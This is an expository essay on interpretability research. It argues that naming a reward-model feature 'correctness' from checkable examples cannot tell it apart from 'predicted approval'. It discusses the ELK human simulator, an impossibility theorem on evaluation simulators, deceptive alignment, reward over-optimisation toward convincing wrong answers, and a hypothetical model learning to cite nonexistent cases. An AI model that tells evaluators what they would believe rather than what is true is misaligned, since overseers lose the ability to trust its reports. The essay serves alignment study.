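# Circularity in Labelling Reward-Model Features with Human Judgments

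## Reward models, their internal features and how the features are named

A reward model is a neural network that scores a piece of text, usually a language model's answer to a question. People compare two answers and pick the better one, and developers train the network to give that answer the higher score. Developers then use the network's scores to train another model, the one the public will use. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

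People often prefer one answer to another because it looks correct to them. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks want to know whether a reward model also represents whether the answer *is* correct. They can find internal signals that match correctness on test questions, and they can call such a signal "correctness". But people can check the answers to these questions, so the answers that look correct to them are nearly always the ones that are correct, and the name may be based only on people's approval.

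### From comparisons to a score

Most reward models use a formula for paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives it from the assumption that every item has a hidden strength $p$. The chance that a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ is then $i$'s share of their combined strength, $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. If we write each strength as the exponential of a score, $p_i = e^{r_i}$, this becomes

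$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Only the difference between the scores matters. Add 100 to every score and all the predictions stay the same, so a reward of 7 is not a mark out of ten or out of anything else. To train the network, developers take a prompt $x$, the answer $y_c$ that the annotator chose and the answer $y_r$ that the annotator rejected, and adjust the network to make this loss small:

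$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

*Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a pair of scores that we can put through the formula. The prompt asks what mitochondria do in a cell. Response A calls them the powerhouses of the cell, which generate energy through respiration. Response B is longer and sounds more technical, but it wrongly says that mitochondria translate messenger RNA into proteins. An open reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, gave A a score of 1.23 and B a score of −0.92. The difference is 2.15, so the predicted probability that people prefer A is $\sigma(2.15) \approx 0.90$. The loss depends only on these scores and the annotator's choice, not on what the responses say. If the annotator chose A, the loss is about 0.11 and training changes little. If the annotator had chosen B, the loss would be about 2.26, and training would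 push B's score up and A's down, between eight and nine times as hard as it pushes the scores apart in the first case.

At each layer, a language model represents each token of its input as a long list of numbers. The list for the last token at the last layer, called the last hidden state $h$, summarizes the prompt and the answer together. The reward model computes the score by multiplying each number in $h$ by a learned weight and adding up the results: $r(x,y) = h\,W_r$.

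The training therefore makes the score a prediction of approval. Lambert also describes outcome reward models, which developers train on solutions marked 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not, typically for mathematics problems with an answer key. Unlike Bradley–Terry reward models, these have correctness as their training target, at least where an answer key exists.

A network can hit the same target in different ways. Someone betting on which of two proofs a panel of professors will prefer could work through the proofs and back the valid one, or could study what the professors tend to prefer. Similarly, a reward model might contain a *correctness feature*, an internal signal that tracks whether an answer is right, even where the annotators could not tell, and raise the score when that signal is high. It might instead contain a *predicted-approval feature*, which tracks whether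 the annotators would judge the answer right. It might also do neither. Huo and colleagues point out that response A was shorter as well as more accurate, and the two scores alone don't show which difference earned it the higher reward.

Whether a feature represents correctness or predicted approval makes little practical difference as long as the reward model only ranks answers that people could have ranked themselves. It starts to matter when developers train another model to maximise the score. Huo and colleagues describe the reward model as a "suboptimal proxy" for what people want, and the damage from optimising a proxy too hard is usually called reward over-optimisation. Training a model this way is in effect a search for high-scoring answers. If the score depends on a correctness feature, the search favours right answers, even on questions the annotators could not have answered. If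 it depends on a predicted-approval feature, the search favours whatever the annotators would have believed, which on hard questions includes convincing wrong answers.

### Features, probes and sparse autoencoders

A *feature* here is a pattern in a network's internal activity that varies with some property of the input. It is usually a direction, meaning that a particular weighted sum of the numbers at some layer goes up when, for example, the text is in French or contains a refusal.

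A well-established way to look for a feature is to train a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a property off the network's activations. Researchers collect examples, label each one for the property, and test whether the classifier can recover the labels from the activations alone. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, date the heyday of this work to 2016–2019, when researchers probed for properties such as syntactic categories and sentence length and built a large catalogue of what networks encode. They also urge care in drawing conclusions from the presence of information in a network, since a probe can succeed on a property that the network never uses.

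Unlike probes, which find only what their labels describe, *sparse autoencoders* are trained without labels. They address the problem that individual neurons in a neural network rarely represent just one thing. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues describe the usual explanation, superposition, in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions, which works when each feature is rare in the data. A neuron or feature that responds to several unrelated properties is *polysemantic*.

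A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network meant to undo the packing. It rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. In a typical case, the list has about 2,000 numbers and the dictionary has 16,384 entries, of which at most 64 may be active at once. Researchers train the autoencoder to reproduce the original activations as closely as possible under that limit. The training doesn't take meaning into account, so the resulting features are only numbered, and somebody then has to work out what, if anything, each one is about.

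The resulting features are often, but not always, easy to interpret. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) call them "potentially interpretable", which seems about right. The names can also be mistaken or incomplete. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026), a feature that appeared to respond to evaluative language (*think*, *remember*, *must*) also responded to common function words.

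### A naming procedure, step by step

The clearest worked example concerns safety, not correctness. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, wanted to know which internal features lead a reward model to favour safe answers over harmful ones. They proceeded like this:

1. They trained two small reward models, built on Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, on about 102,000 preference pairs from two safety datasets.
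2. They trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from three quarters of the way up the reward model. They began with general text and moved on to the safety data, where they used only the last token of each sentence, on the grounds that such tokens carry information about the whole context.
3. For each feature $i$ they added up its activation over all the chosen responses, $h_i^+$, and over all the rejected ones, $h_i^-$, and computed a contrast score:
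$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}.$$
The constant $C$ is the average of $h^+ + h^-$ over all features, and it stops features that are hardly ever active from getting extreme scores. With $C = 100$, totals of 300 and 100 give a score of 0.4, while totals of 3 and 1 give about 0.02.
4. They took the features with the largest contrast, positive or negative, showed the language model GPT-4o the passages on which each one is active, and asked it to rate the feature's relevance to safety from 1 to 5.
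5. They kept only the features with a rating of 5. That left 32.

Feature 1472 had the highest contrast score, 0.59. GPT-4o gave it a 5 and described it as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. This description is surprising because a positive contrast score means the feature was more active on the chosen responses, the ones people preferred. The feature may respond to answers that mention the harm in order to refuse. If so, GPT-4o's description fits the subject of the passages better than the feature's role in the reward.

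There is good evidence that the 32 features are related to safety as the datasets define it. Shi and colleagues used them to find the training pairs that most strongly favoured safe behaviour, flipped the labels on those pairs, which made up 5% of the data, and retrained the reward model. For the smaller model, accuracy on a safety benchmark fell from 92.3% to 71.8%, while accuracy on ordinary chat did not fall. Flipping the labels on the same number of randomly chosen pairs did not change safety accuracy.

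The same steps would yield a "correctness" feature if the data were about correctness, so it matters where human judgment enters. It enters in step 1, where people's preferences decide which response counts as chosen, and again, less visibly, in step 4. Shi and colleagues justify their reliance on GPT-4o by comparing it with human raters on 500 randomly drawn features. The two gave identical ratings for over 80% of the features and never differed by more than two points. This is a fair reason to treat GPT-4o as a substitute for a human reader, but not as anything better. That is arguably tolerable for safety, because what people find harmful is a large part of what "harmful" means, but the validity of a proof does not depend on its readers in the same way.

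### How "correctness" gets its name in practice

Huo and colleagues built a benchmark, MRMBench, that covers six "preference dimensions": correctness, harmlessness, helpfulness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each dimension, they freeze a reward model and train a probe on its last hidden state, which the model uses to compute its score. The correctness probe sorts answers into "correct" and "incorrect". By calling correctness a preference dimension, they describe it as one aspect of what people prefer.

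The labels come from *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), a dataset in which about 200 contractors in the United States rated each answer for correctness from 0 to 4. Huo and colleagues label answers rated 3 or 4 "correct" and the rest "incorrect", which gives 7,848 correct and 5,148 incorrect answers for training the probe.

The correctness rating also covers more than truth. Under HelpSteer's guidelines, a correct response must be factual and cover everything in the instruction. In one worked example, the instruction is to summarize a passage about blue light in two sentences, and a response that only copies the passage's first sentence gets a 1 for correctness. That response contains no false statement, but it would count as "incorrect" under the MRMBench rule. Correctness and overall helpfulness ratings have a correlation of 0.85 in the dataset, so a probe that had learned only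 whether people found a response helpful would predict the correctness rating well.

The raters also don't always agree. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), a later dataset of the same type with about 1,000 annotators, agreement on correctness started at a Cohen's kappa of 0.47, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Clearer guidelines raised it to 0.72. Discarding the roughly 10% of answers on which annotators differed most about helpfulness raised it to 0.79. This filtering is sensible when building a dataset, but it also means that the answers people found hardest to judge are the most likely to be removed.

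In the MRMBench tables, probing the best reward model gives 77.2% on the two-way correctness task. The score is 72.6% for GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, a reward model that Huo and colleagues use as an example of successful preference training, and 69.4% for their baseline, the chat model LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct. So most of the information the probe detects is present in the chat model without any reward-model training.

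Even these figures may overstate what the probes detect. Two reward models built on different base models, one on Gemma and one on OpenLLaMA, have identical results on four of the six tasks, including 74.5% on correctness. The most likely explanation is that each probe gave the same answer to every item, in which case 74.5% is the share of "correct" answers in the test set. If so, the 72.6% is worse than always answering "correct", and the best probe beats that strategy by less than three percentage points. These results are weak evidence that reward models have a correctness feature, but they do not rule one out, since the information could be in another layer or in a form that a linear classifier misses.

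Some researchers build the named features into the reward model itself. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) introduce SARM, which cuts a language model off at its midpoint, attaches a sparse autoencoder there and computes the reward directly from the autoencoder's features, as $r = \sum_i z_i w_i$, where $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ and $w_i$ its learned weight. GPT-4o again names the features; for example, "Calculations and programming" increases the reward and "Derogatory and offensive" decreases it. The 4-billion-parameter version still scored higher on a standard reward-model benchmark than every model in their comparison.

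This settles which features enter the score, but not what they mean. Feature 57250, "Numerical calculations and problem-solving", has a positive weight, and the passages that activate it include two calculations of the heat absorbed by some water. The fragments appear to show the same calculation, but one answer is 2,496 joules and the other is 2,508, so at least one must be wrong. The feature seems to track the presence of a worked calculation, which people like to see, and GPT-4o's name for it is suitable because it doesn't imply that the calculation is correct. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their training method does not guarantee that features will match the concepts people have in mind.

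### The evaluator's horizon

Researchers routinely test reward models on questions with known answers, checking whether the model scores the right answers higher. These tests are useful, but their limits give a reason to look inside the model as well. Barez and colleagues argue that purely behavioural methods are not robust to sophisticated failures such as deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well in training while pursuing some other aim. Behavioural tests also have a simpler limit, which applies even without deception.

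Every such test needs a person or an answer key to mark the answers. The *evaluator's horizon* is the boundary beyond which the people judging outputs can no longer tell whether an output is correct. An output inside that boundary is a *checkable example*. Many of the HelpSteer prompts lead to checkable examples because they ask for a summary or an extract of a text that the annotator has on the screen. A long proof in an unfamiliar field, or a large program with a subtle flaw, may lie outside the horizon. A reward model that follows correctness and one that follows predicted approval give nearly the same scores on checkable examples, but their scores diverge beyond the horizon, where evaluators cannot tell which score is right.

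Researchers might be able to use an internal feature to assess outputs that no one can check. They would identify the correctness feature on examples that people can check, then measure it on the outputs they can't. This depends on having identified the right feature, and the only examples available for identifying it are ones that people can check.

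## The argument that a feature's name inherits the evaluator's limits

The case against the name "correctness" goes like this:

1. Researchers call a feature "correctness", and not "predicted approval", because it matches examples whose correctness they know.
2. They know whether an answer is correct only when the answer lies inside the evaluator's horizon.
3. Inside the horizon, evaluators approve of the correct answers and reject the wrong ones.
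4. A correctness feature and a predicted-approval feature therefore match the known examples equally well.
5. The two features differ only beyond the horizon, which is where researchers hope to use the one they have found.
6. The match therefore gives them no reason to expect that the feature will follow correctness, as opposed to approval, in the place where they hope to use it.

A reward model might contain an excellent correctness feature, and researchers might even have found it, but they can't establish that they have from a good match on checkable examples.

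The premise most open to attack is that names depend only on matching. A correctness feature might have to obey the laws of logic in a way that a predicted-approval feature would not, or it might do a different job inside the network. The premise that evaluators never err inside the horizon is, strictly speaking, false, but dropping it weakens the correctness reading further.

### The argument in symbols

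Let $H$ be the set of answers that people can check. For each answer $x$, let $c(x)$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let $a(x)$ be 1 if the evaluators would approve of it and 0 if they would not. A feature $f$ gives each answer a number, $f(x)$. To test whether a name $n$ suits the feature, researchers compare $f(x)$ with $n(x)$ on the checkable answers, so their score has the form

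$$\text{score}(f,n) = S\big(\{(x,\, f(x),\, n(x)) : x \in H\}\big),$$

where $S$ could be accuracy, correlation, the loss of a probe or anything else. Now suppose that $c(x) = a(x)$ for every $x$ in $H$. The set inside the brackets is then the same whether $n$ is $c$ or $a$, so

$$\text{score}(f,c) = \text{score}(f,a).$$

This proof holds for any $S$ and any size of $H$. Researchers usually guard against self-deception by testing a probe on examples held back from its training, but those examples must also be checkable, so they are in $H$ too.

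The result also holds for richer tests. We could replace $f(x)$ with a full record of the network's activity, add the effects of switching features off, or include the network's activity on answers that nobody can check. The two names still tie as long as the calculation uses each name only through its labels on $H$. To break the tie, researchers need a further expectation, from a source other than the labels, about how a correctness feature would differ from a predicted-approval feature.

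It may help to put this in terms of probability. If $D$ is the data on the checkable examples, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{correctness} \mid D)}{P(\text{approval} \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid \text{correctness})}{P(D \mid \text{approval})} \times \frac{P(\text{correctness})}{P(\text{approval})}.$$

Both readings predict the same data, so the first fraction on the right is 1. A researcher who starts out thinking that correctness is three times as likely as approval should still think so after 800 examples or 800,000. The examples do count against readings that fit them badly, such as "length of the answer". The three-to-one odds may be reasonable, but the labels don't justify them.

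### A worked example

Suppose we have 1,000 answers, of which people can check 800. On those 800, correctness and approval agree every time. The other 200 lie beyond the evaluator's horizon, and only an all-knowing observer could fill in this table:

| The 200 uncheckable answers | Evaluators would approve | Evaluators would reject |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70 | 30 |
| Wrong | 60 | 40 |

Approval matches the truth on $70 + 40 = 110$ of the 200, or 55%, which is hardly better than tossing a coin. If developers used a perfect predicted-approval feature to pick out the good answers, they would accept 130 answers, 60 of them wrong. The researchers who named the feature would have had no warning of this, because they saw a match of 800 out of 800, just as they would have with a perfect correctness feature.

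Suppose instead that the evaluators mislabelled 16 of the 800 answers, six by random slips and ten because fluent, confident writing led them to miss an error. Neither feature can match the random slips, but the other ten mistakes are predictable, so the predicted-approval feature matches them. It agrees with 794 labels, while the correctness feature agrees with 784. Researchers who search the network for the feature that best fits their "correctness" labels will pick the predicted-approval feature and call it "correctness". Training the reward model on the same ten mistakes also rewards the network for representing what evaluators will think.

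Better evaluators can rule out some readings of a feature, but not all of them. Suppose a panel with more time and expertise settles 50 of the 200 difficult answers and finds that ordinary approval was wrong on 20 of them. If a feature matches the panel's verdicts on those 20, it can't be tracking ordinary approval, which was the reading that seemed most worrying. But it may still be tracking *predicted panel approval*. The panel's verdicts match the truth on all 850 answers that somebody can now check, so the proof above applies again, with a larger $H$ and a different $a$. On the remaining 150 answers, ordinary approval is wrong 70 times, and nobody knows how often the panel would be wrong.

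The panel's judgments never appeared in the reward model's training, so it might seem odd for the model to predict them. I think this makes the panel result better evidence for correctness than the tie alone suggests. But reward models start out as language models, whose training text includes a great deal of expert writing, so the feature could instead represent "what a careful expert would accept". Such a feature would also match the panel's judgments on all 20 answers.

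A correctness feature in a real network would also be wrong sometimes, because it can reflect only the network's best estimate of what is correct. Suppose a feature matches the panel's judgment on 14 of the 20 answers. This is strong evidence against the feature tracking ordinary approval, but we would expect the same result from either an imperfect correctness feature or an imperfect prediction of the panel's judgment.

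### The SmartVault and its two reporters

The best-known version of the argument is a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), in which an AI guards a diamond in a building called the SmartVault. The AI contains a *predictor*, which takes camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and developers train a model, in effect a reward model, to predict these judgments. The AI then searches for actions that this model would rate highly.

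Some sequences of actions keep the diamond safe, but others let a thief replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond. The predicted footage looks equally good in all these cases. The predictor must represent the tampering somewhere, because otherwise it could not predict what the camera would show. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a *reporter*, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. Developers can train the reporter only on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

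Two different reporters would pass this training. To describe them, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human each represent the world as a Bayes net, a web of variables linked by probabilities. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into the human's. For instance, the predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the human has a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "in a robber's pack". The direct translator searches the points for the diamond and reports where it is. The *human simulator* uses only the footage and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would conclude, and reports that conclusion even if it is wrong.

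On simple scenes these answers are the same, so the two reporters have identical loss. Christiano and colleagues argue only that it isn't obvious which reporter training would produce. They want a method that works in the worst case, so it is enough for their purpose that training could plausibly produce the human simulator. To judge how reliable a particular feature is, we need to know how likely that failure is, which we can't learn from the thought experiment.

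The direct translator corresponds to a correctness feature and the human simulator to a predicted-approval feature. If anything, this comparison overstates how much a reward model needs to represent correctness. The SmartVault's predictor needs to represent what happens to the diamond because that affects the footage. A reward model needs to represent correctness only to the extent that doing so helps it predict approval, which may not be much when the evaluator can't tell whether an answer is correct.

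Christiano and colleagues also discuss mistakes in the labels, which favour the human simulator for the reason given above. They are not very worried about these mistakes, because developers could penalise the reporter only for answers that a person is confident are wrong, or train AI critics to point out how a human judgment might be mistaken. If 10,000 examples were enough to train the direct translator, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would do no harm. They see the tie between the human simulator and the direct translator on perfect data as the more fundamental obstacle.

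Their attempts to break the tie with better data run into the same difficulty as the stronger panel. In one proposal, a trusted person operates the SmartVault, tries to fool the people watching and then labels the footage. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer gives wrong answers, so training penalises it. But training doesn't penalise a reporter that simulates an observer who checks all hundred. That reporter fails only later, when the AI uses a trick that depends on physics no human understands.

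In another proposal, AI assistants help people learn enough to label harder scenes. The bad reporter then simulates the best-informed human that such help can produce. Christiano and colleagues suspect that people would still be unable to learn some of what the predictor learns in training, because teaching them everything it represents might take far more computing power than training it did. Each improvement lets the evaluators label harder scenes, but a reporter that simulates the improved evaluators still fits all their labels.

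*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to use this sequence of better and better evaluators by training a language model on judgments from several levels of oversight, each labelled with its level. The hope is that the model will learn the trend, so that in deployment users can ask for the answer that an "ideal" evaluator would accept. This seems worth trying, and it may well give better answers than training at one fixed level. But nobody has examples from the ideal evaluator. The model might extend the trend towards the truth or towards whatever the most impressive human panel would say, and the two could agree at every level of oversight in the training data.

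### The same problem inside the network

Developers train a reporter, whereas researchers who study a reward model's features examine a network that already exists. One might hope that this puts the researchers in a better position.

Interpretability researchers have considered this hope in a simplified setting with two classifiers of factual statements. One sorts statements by whether they are true, and the other by whether smart humans think they are true. The two agree on every statement that humans can reliably judge, so their outputs on these statements can't distinguish them. Researchers therefore split each classifier's activity into features and look at which ones it relies on. Suppose the first relies on a feature for "true" and the second on a feature for "true according to smart humans". The researchers still need to work out which feature is which. Features are usually named by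 the text that activates them, but these statements activate both features, so they can't distinguish the features either.

Looking inside the model can still be useful. The same method has worked when the competing features were for gender and profession, which people can easily tell apart. It might also work for some kinds of tampering in the SmartVault, because a classifier that relies on appearances would probably have to use features related to cameras, while one that relies on the diamond's location would not. So researchers should look for a similar giveaway in reward models, such as a predicted-approval feature that draws on information about what the reader knows. I'm not sure they would find one, because a network could predict approval without representing a reader. For example, it could estimate whether the answer is right and add a bonus for confident prose.

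Christiano and colleagues raise the same concern about interpretability. Researchers who find a neuron that seems to stand for the diamond might have found a "human thinks there is a diamond" neuron instead. The paper suggests that the neuron's relationships to other neurons might show which one they have found. Christiano and colleagues worry more about cases where a familiar concept corresponds to a very complicated function of the network's activity, because researchers with enough freedom in choosing the function can end up inventing the structure they were looking for.

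Mathematical logic gives a reason to take this worry seriously. In logic, a sentence is true or false only under an *interpretation*, which assigns a meaning to each of its symbols. Any consistent set of first-order sentences has an interpretation that makes them all true, whatever their author meant. Suppose we build an interpretation from a network's activity and require it to make the evaluators' labels true. Finding one that fits shows little about whether it is the interpretation they intended. The word "diamond" could refer to the network's representation of eggs, if eggs happened to appear in the right places. If the evaluators got something wrong, a scrambled interpretation that makes their mistake "true" will fit the labels better than the intended one.

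Adding labelled examples rules out the more far-fetched readings of a feature, which fit the labels only by accident. Suppose a sparse autoencoder has a dictionary of 16,384 features, each randomly on or off with equal probability for each example. The chance that a particular feature matches 14 labels is $2^{-14}$, or one in 16,384, so we should expect about one perfect match in the dictionary. With 800 labels, the expected number of matches falls to $2^{-786}$, which is effectively zero. Real features aren't independent coin tosses, but more examples still eliminate accidental fits. They don't rule out the reading that a feature tracks predicted approval, because that reading doesn't fit by accident.

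### What the impossibility theorem covers

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, formalise the story of the two reporters as a theorem. They consider an agent that answers questions and an evaluator that gives a reward of 1 when the answer matches the evaluator's own best guess and 0 otherwise. An *honest* agent gives the answer it considers most probable. An *evaluation simulator*, their more general term for the human simulator, gives the answer the evaluator would believe.

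One example from Friedl and colleagues is an agent that learns to say whether computer code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. Suppose every label in training is right. The agent might learn to predict whether code is correct or what the engineer would say. Both policies are optimal in training, but they give different answers on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues call the outcome "underdetermined".

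They prove two main results. The first concerns evaluators who make *learnable* mistakes in training, meaning mistakes that the agent could predict from the information it has. In that case every optimal agent is an evaluation simulator, because wrong answers are rewarded on the questions where the evaluator is predictably wrong, and an honest agent therefore earns less reward than it could. This generalizes the calculation with 794 and 784 labels.

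The second result covers evaluators who make no mistakes in training but would make some in other circumstances. In training, the same policies are optimal for the goals "say what is true" and "say what the evaluator believes". Outside training, the two goals lead to different answers to at least one question. If the training method is *indifferent* between agents that do equally well in training, it may therefore produce the evaluation simulator.

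The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty but doesn't quantify the risk of dishonesty. It also depends heavily on the indifference condition. Friedl and colleagues define a method as indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. Someone who suspects that training naturally favours honest agents will reject that condition, and the theorem gives them no reason to change their mind. But it does establish that perfect feedback isn't enough, so they need a further reason to expect honesty.

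A reward model's score is meant to be an evaluation simulator. The theorem doesn't settle whether the model also contains a correctness feature or whether anyone could recognise it. Friedl and colleagues define an agent as a map from circumstances to policies, which specifies how it would answer in any situation but leaves out its activations and weights. A method that inspected the network's internal activity and favoured honest agents on that basis would not be indifferent, so the second result would not apply to it. Friedl and colleagues list using interpretability to provide feedback among the directions they would like others to pursue.

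To extend the theorem to methods that read a network's internals, we would need an extra premise, roughly that researchers choose a way of reading the internals only by how well it does on checkable examples, and that nothing else they know favours a reading that tracks the truth over one that tracks the evaluator's beliefs. With that premise, researchers have no more basis for choosing between the readings than for choosing between the agents, and the same proof applies.

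The premise is nearly true of a plain probe, which researchers train on labels and then judge by labels. It is much less clear that the premise is true of every method. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* defends a similar claim about how to convince people that an AI is misaligned. It argues that evidence from a model's internals must rest at least partly on behaviour. For example, malign-looking reasoning inside a model would be more persuasive if it also predicted what the model went on to do. If that is right, people will trust a reading of internals largely because of predictions they can check, and the evaluator's horizon limits those predictions. But "at least partly" is a weaker condition than the extra premise, which requires the evidence to come *entirely* from checkable examples.

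Another option is not to name the feature at all. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, the Alignment Research Center's follow-up to its SmartVault report, proposes learning why the predictor normally predicts a visible diamond and raising an alarm when it predicts one for some other reason. Nobody would have to identify a feature for "the diamond is really there". This is attractive for the SmartVault, where the normal reason is that the diamond *is* there. It looks less promising for a reward model. If the model gives high scores to checkable answers because it predicts approval, then a convincing wrong answer beyond the horizon would get its high score for the same reason and raise no alarm.

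### Circular reasoning or underdetermination

An argument is circular if its conclusion is among its premises. Some uses of the word "correctness" are circular in this way. Suppose researchers train a probe on ratings like those in HelpSteer and conclude from the probe's success that the reward model represents correctness and not merely what people rate as correct. They have assumed that the ratings stand for correctness, which is the point in dispute.

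But researchers can break that circle without solving the problem. They could take their labels from an answer key or computer-checked proofs instead of human judgments, which would make their premises true and independent of their conclusion. But if evaluators would have given the same verdicts on those examples, the labels would still fit both readings. Philosophers call this *underdetermination*: more than one hypothesis accounts for sound data. I think this describes the general problem better than circularity does. Independent labels remove circularity, but resolving underdetermination requires examples on which the two readings disagree, or a reason to prefer one reading that doesn't come from labels.

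An obvious objection is that every set of observations fits countless hypotheses, yet scientists still manage to draw conclusions. Christiano and colleagues mention a reporter that answers correctly unless the year is 2022, in which case it says "banana". No data from before 2022 could rule it out, but they set it aside because ordinary training methods disfavour such contrived solutions. By the same reasoning, the objection goes, we could set predicted approval aside too.

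Developers train reward models to predict approval, so predicted approval isn't contrived in the way that saying "banana" in 2022 is. Simplicity doesn't clearly favour correctness either. Christiano and colleagues consider the argument that a direct translator should be simpler than a human simulator, because it needs only a dictionary between two sets of concepts, while the simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning. They reply that the dictionary could be very long if the network's concepts were sufficiently unlike ours. The argument is weaker still for a reward model, which is trained to predict human judgments and so needs the machinery for that anyway.

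On the other hand, the most efficient way for a reward model to predict approval may well be to compute the right answer first and then adjust for the mistakes people tend to make. Such a model would contain both a correctness feature and an approval feature, with the first feeding into the second, and the two would look almost exactly alike on the checkable examples.

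## How reliable names are where humans can check

Feature names can be wrong even on examples humans can check. Right and wrong answers also differ in length, layout and vocabulary, and researchers can easily give an ambitious name to a feature that tracks one of those. The argument above assumes that features are clean and well named on every checkable example, and questions only how they behave on examples humans can't check.

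### Good reasoning or a finished solution

*Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* gives a frank account of how this happens. The researchers took a public collection of solutions that language models had written during reinforcement learning, each with a reward between −1 and 3. They applied the label "good reasoning" to 1,000 solutions with a reward of at least 2, and "bad reasoning" to 1,000 with a reward of at most 0.5. They then trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary language model, as it processed these solutions.

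To see whether the features separated the two classes, they used the *silhouette score*. For each solution, let $a$ be its average distance from the others in its own class and $b$ its average distance from those in the other class. Its silhouette is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

and the score is the average over all solutions. A score near 1 means two tight, distant clusters, and a score near 0 means that the classes overlap. With all 16,384 features, the score was 0.005. The researchers then kept only the features that separated the classes individually and plotted the solutions with UMAP, an algorithm that compresses many dimensions into a few while keeping neighbours close together. The score rose to 0.79.

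The researchers selected features that separated these 2,000 solutions and then measured the separation on the same 2,000, so the result doesn't justify calling the features "good reasoning". As a control, they repeated the procedure with a ready-made autoencoder for the same model, trained on ordinary text without rewards. None of its features separated the classes well enough to pass the selection threshold, and a plot of the 50 most different ones scored 0.02. So the 0.79 depended on training an autoencoder on this particular collection. The control doesn't show whether sorting by reward mattered or whether any autoencoder trained on similar solutions would have done as well.

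Other controls used only the text, not the network. The measure was AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen good solution higher than a randomly chosen bad one, so guessing gives 0.5. A simple classifier based on how often words and short phrases occur reached 0.83 in cross-validation and 0.75 on held-out solutions. Another reached 0.70 using only the solution's length, whether its reasoning section had a closing tag and whether it had a boxed final answer. Length alone gave 0.60. The boxed answer alone is enough for about 0.65, since 99% of the good solutions had one, compared with 69% of the bad ones.

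The researchers conclude that the features mostly track *solution completeness*, meaning whether the model produced a finished, well-formed answer. That is slightly more than the controls establish. The 0.70 figure has an uncertainty of ±0.20, a range that includes chance, and the word classifier still scored 0.83 after they removed digits and answer-formatting terms, so the wording of the classes must also differ in some other way. The evaluation sets were small, the results come from single runs, and nobody tested whether the features affect the model's output. Still, if a classifier that only counts words can separate the classes this well, the separation among the features is poor evidence that the network represents the quality of the reasoning.

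The data for a better test of this name already exist. About 990 of the good solutions and 690 of the bad ones have boxed answers, so researchers could compare only those, matched for length. A reward model's training data may well contain the same pattern. If annotators usually choose the finished answer, a feature for finished answers will look very much like a feature for correct ones.

### One feature with several meanings

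The choice of dataset can also mislead researchers when a feature is polysemantic. In an early demonstration, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) collected the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, a language model from 2018. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora were about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with dates, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher who saw only one of these lists could have confidently given the neuron a name that didn't fit the other two.

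Bolukbasi and colleagues found the same thing with other neurons, which showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each across four collections of text. They also tested random directions, which nobody would expect to mean anything. Two annotators both saw a pattern in 82% of the lists from random directions, 80% of those from neurons and only 14% of lists of random sentences. Part of their explanation is that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble each other. Each collection also occupies its own region of activation space, so what those sentences have in common changes from one collection to the next.

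A made-up example shows how such a feature could pass as "correctness". Suppose a feature in a reward model responds to arithmetic that works out and also to citations of court cases. Researchers test it on two sets of 100 answers, half of them correct:

| | Correct answers that activate it | Wrong answers that activate it | Match with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 47 of 50 | 3 of 50 | 94% |
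| Law | 25 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 40% |

Researchers who had only the mathematics answers would call this feature "correctness". Testing it on more mathematics wouldn't change their minds, because mathematics answers don't cite court cases. If the feature raises the reward, a model trained to maximise that reward could learn to cite cases whether or not they exist. Researchers would see the mistake as soon as they looked at the legal answers, and the evaluator can check all 200 answers.

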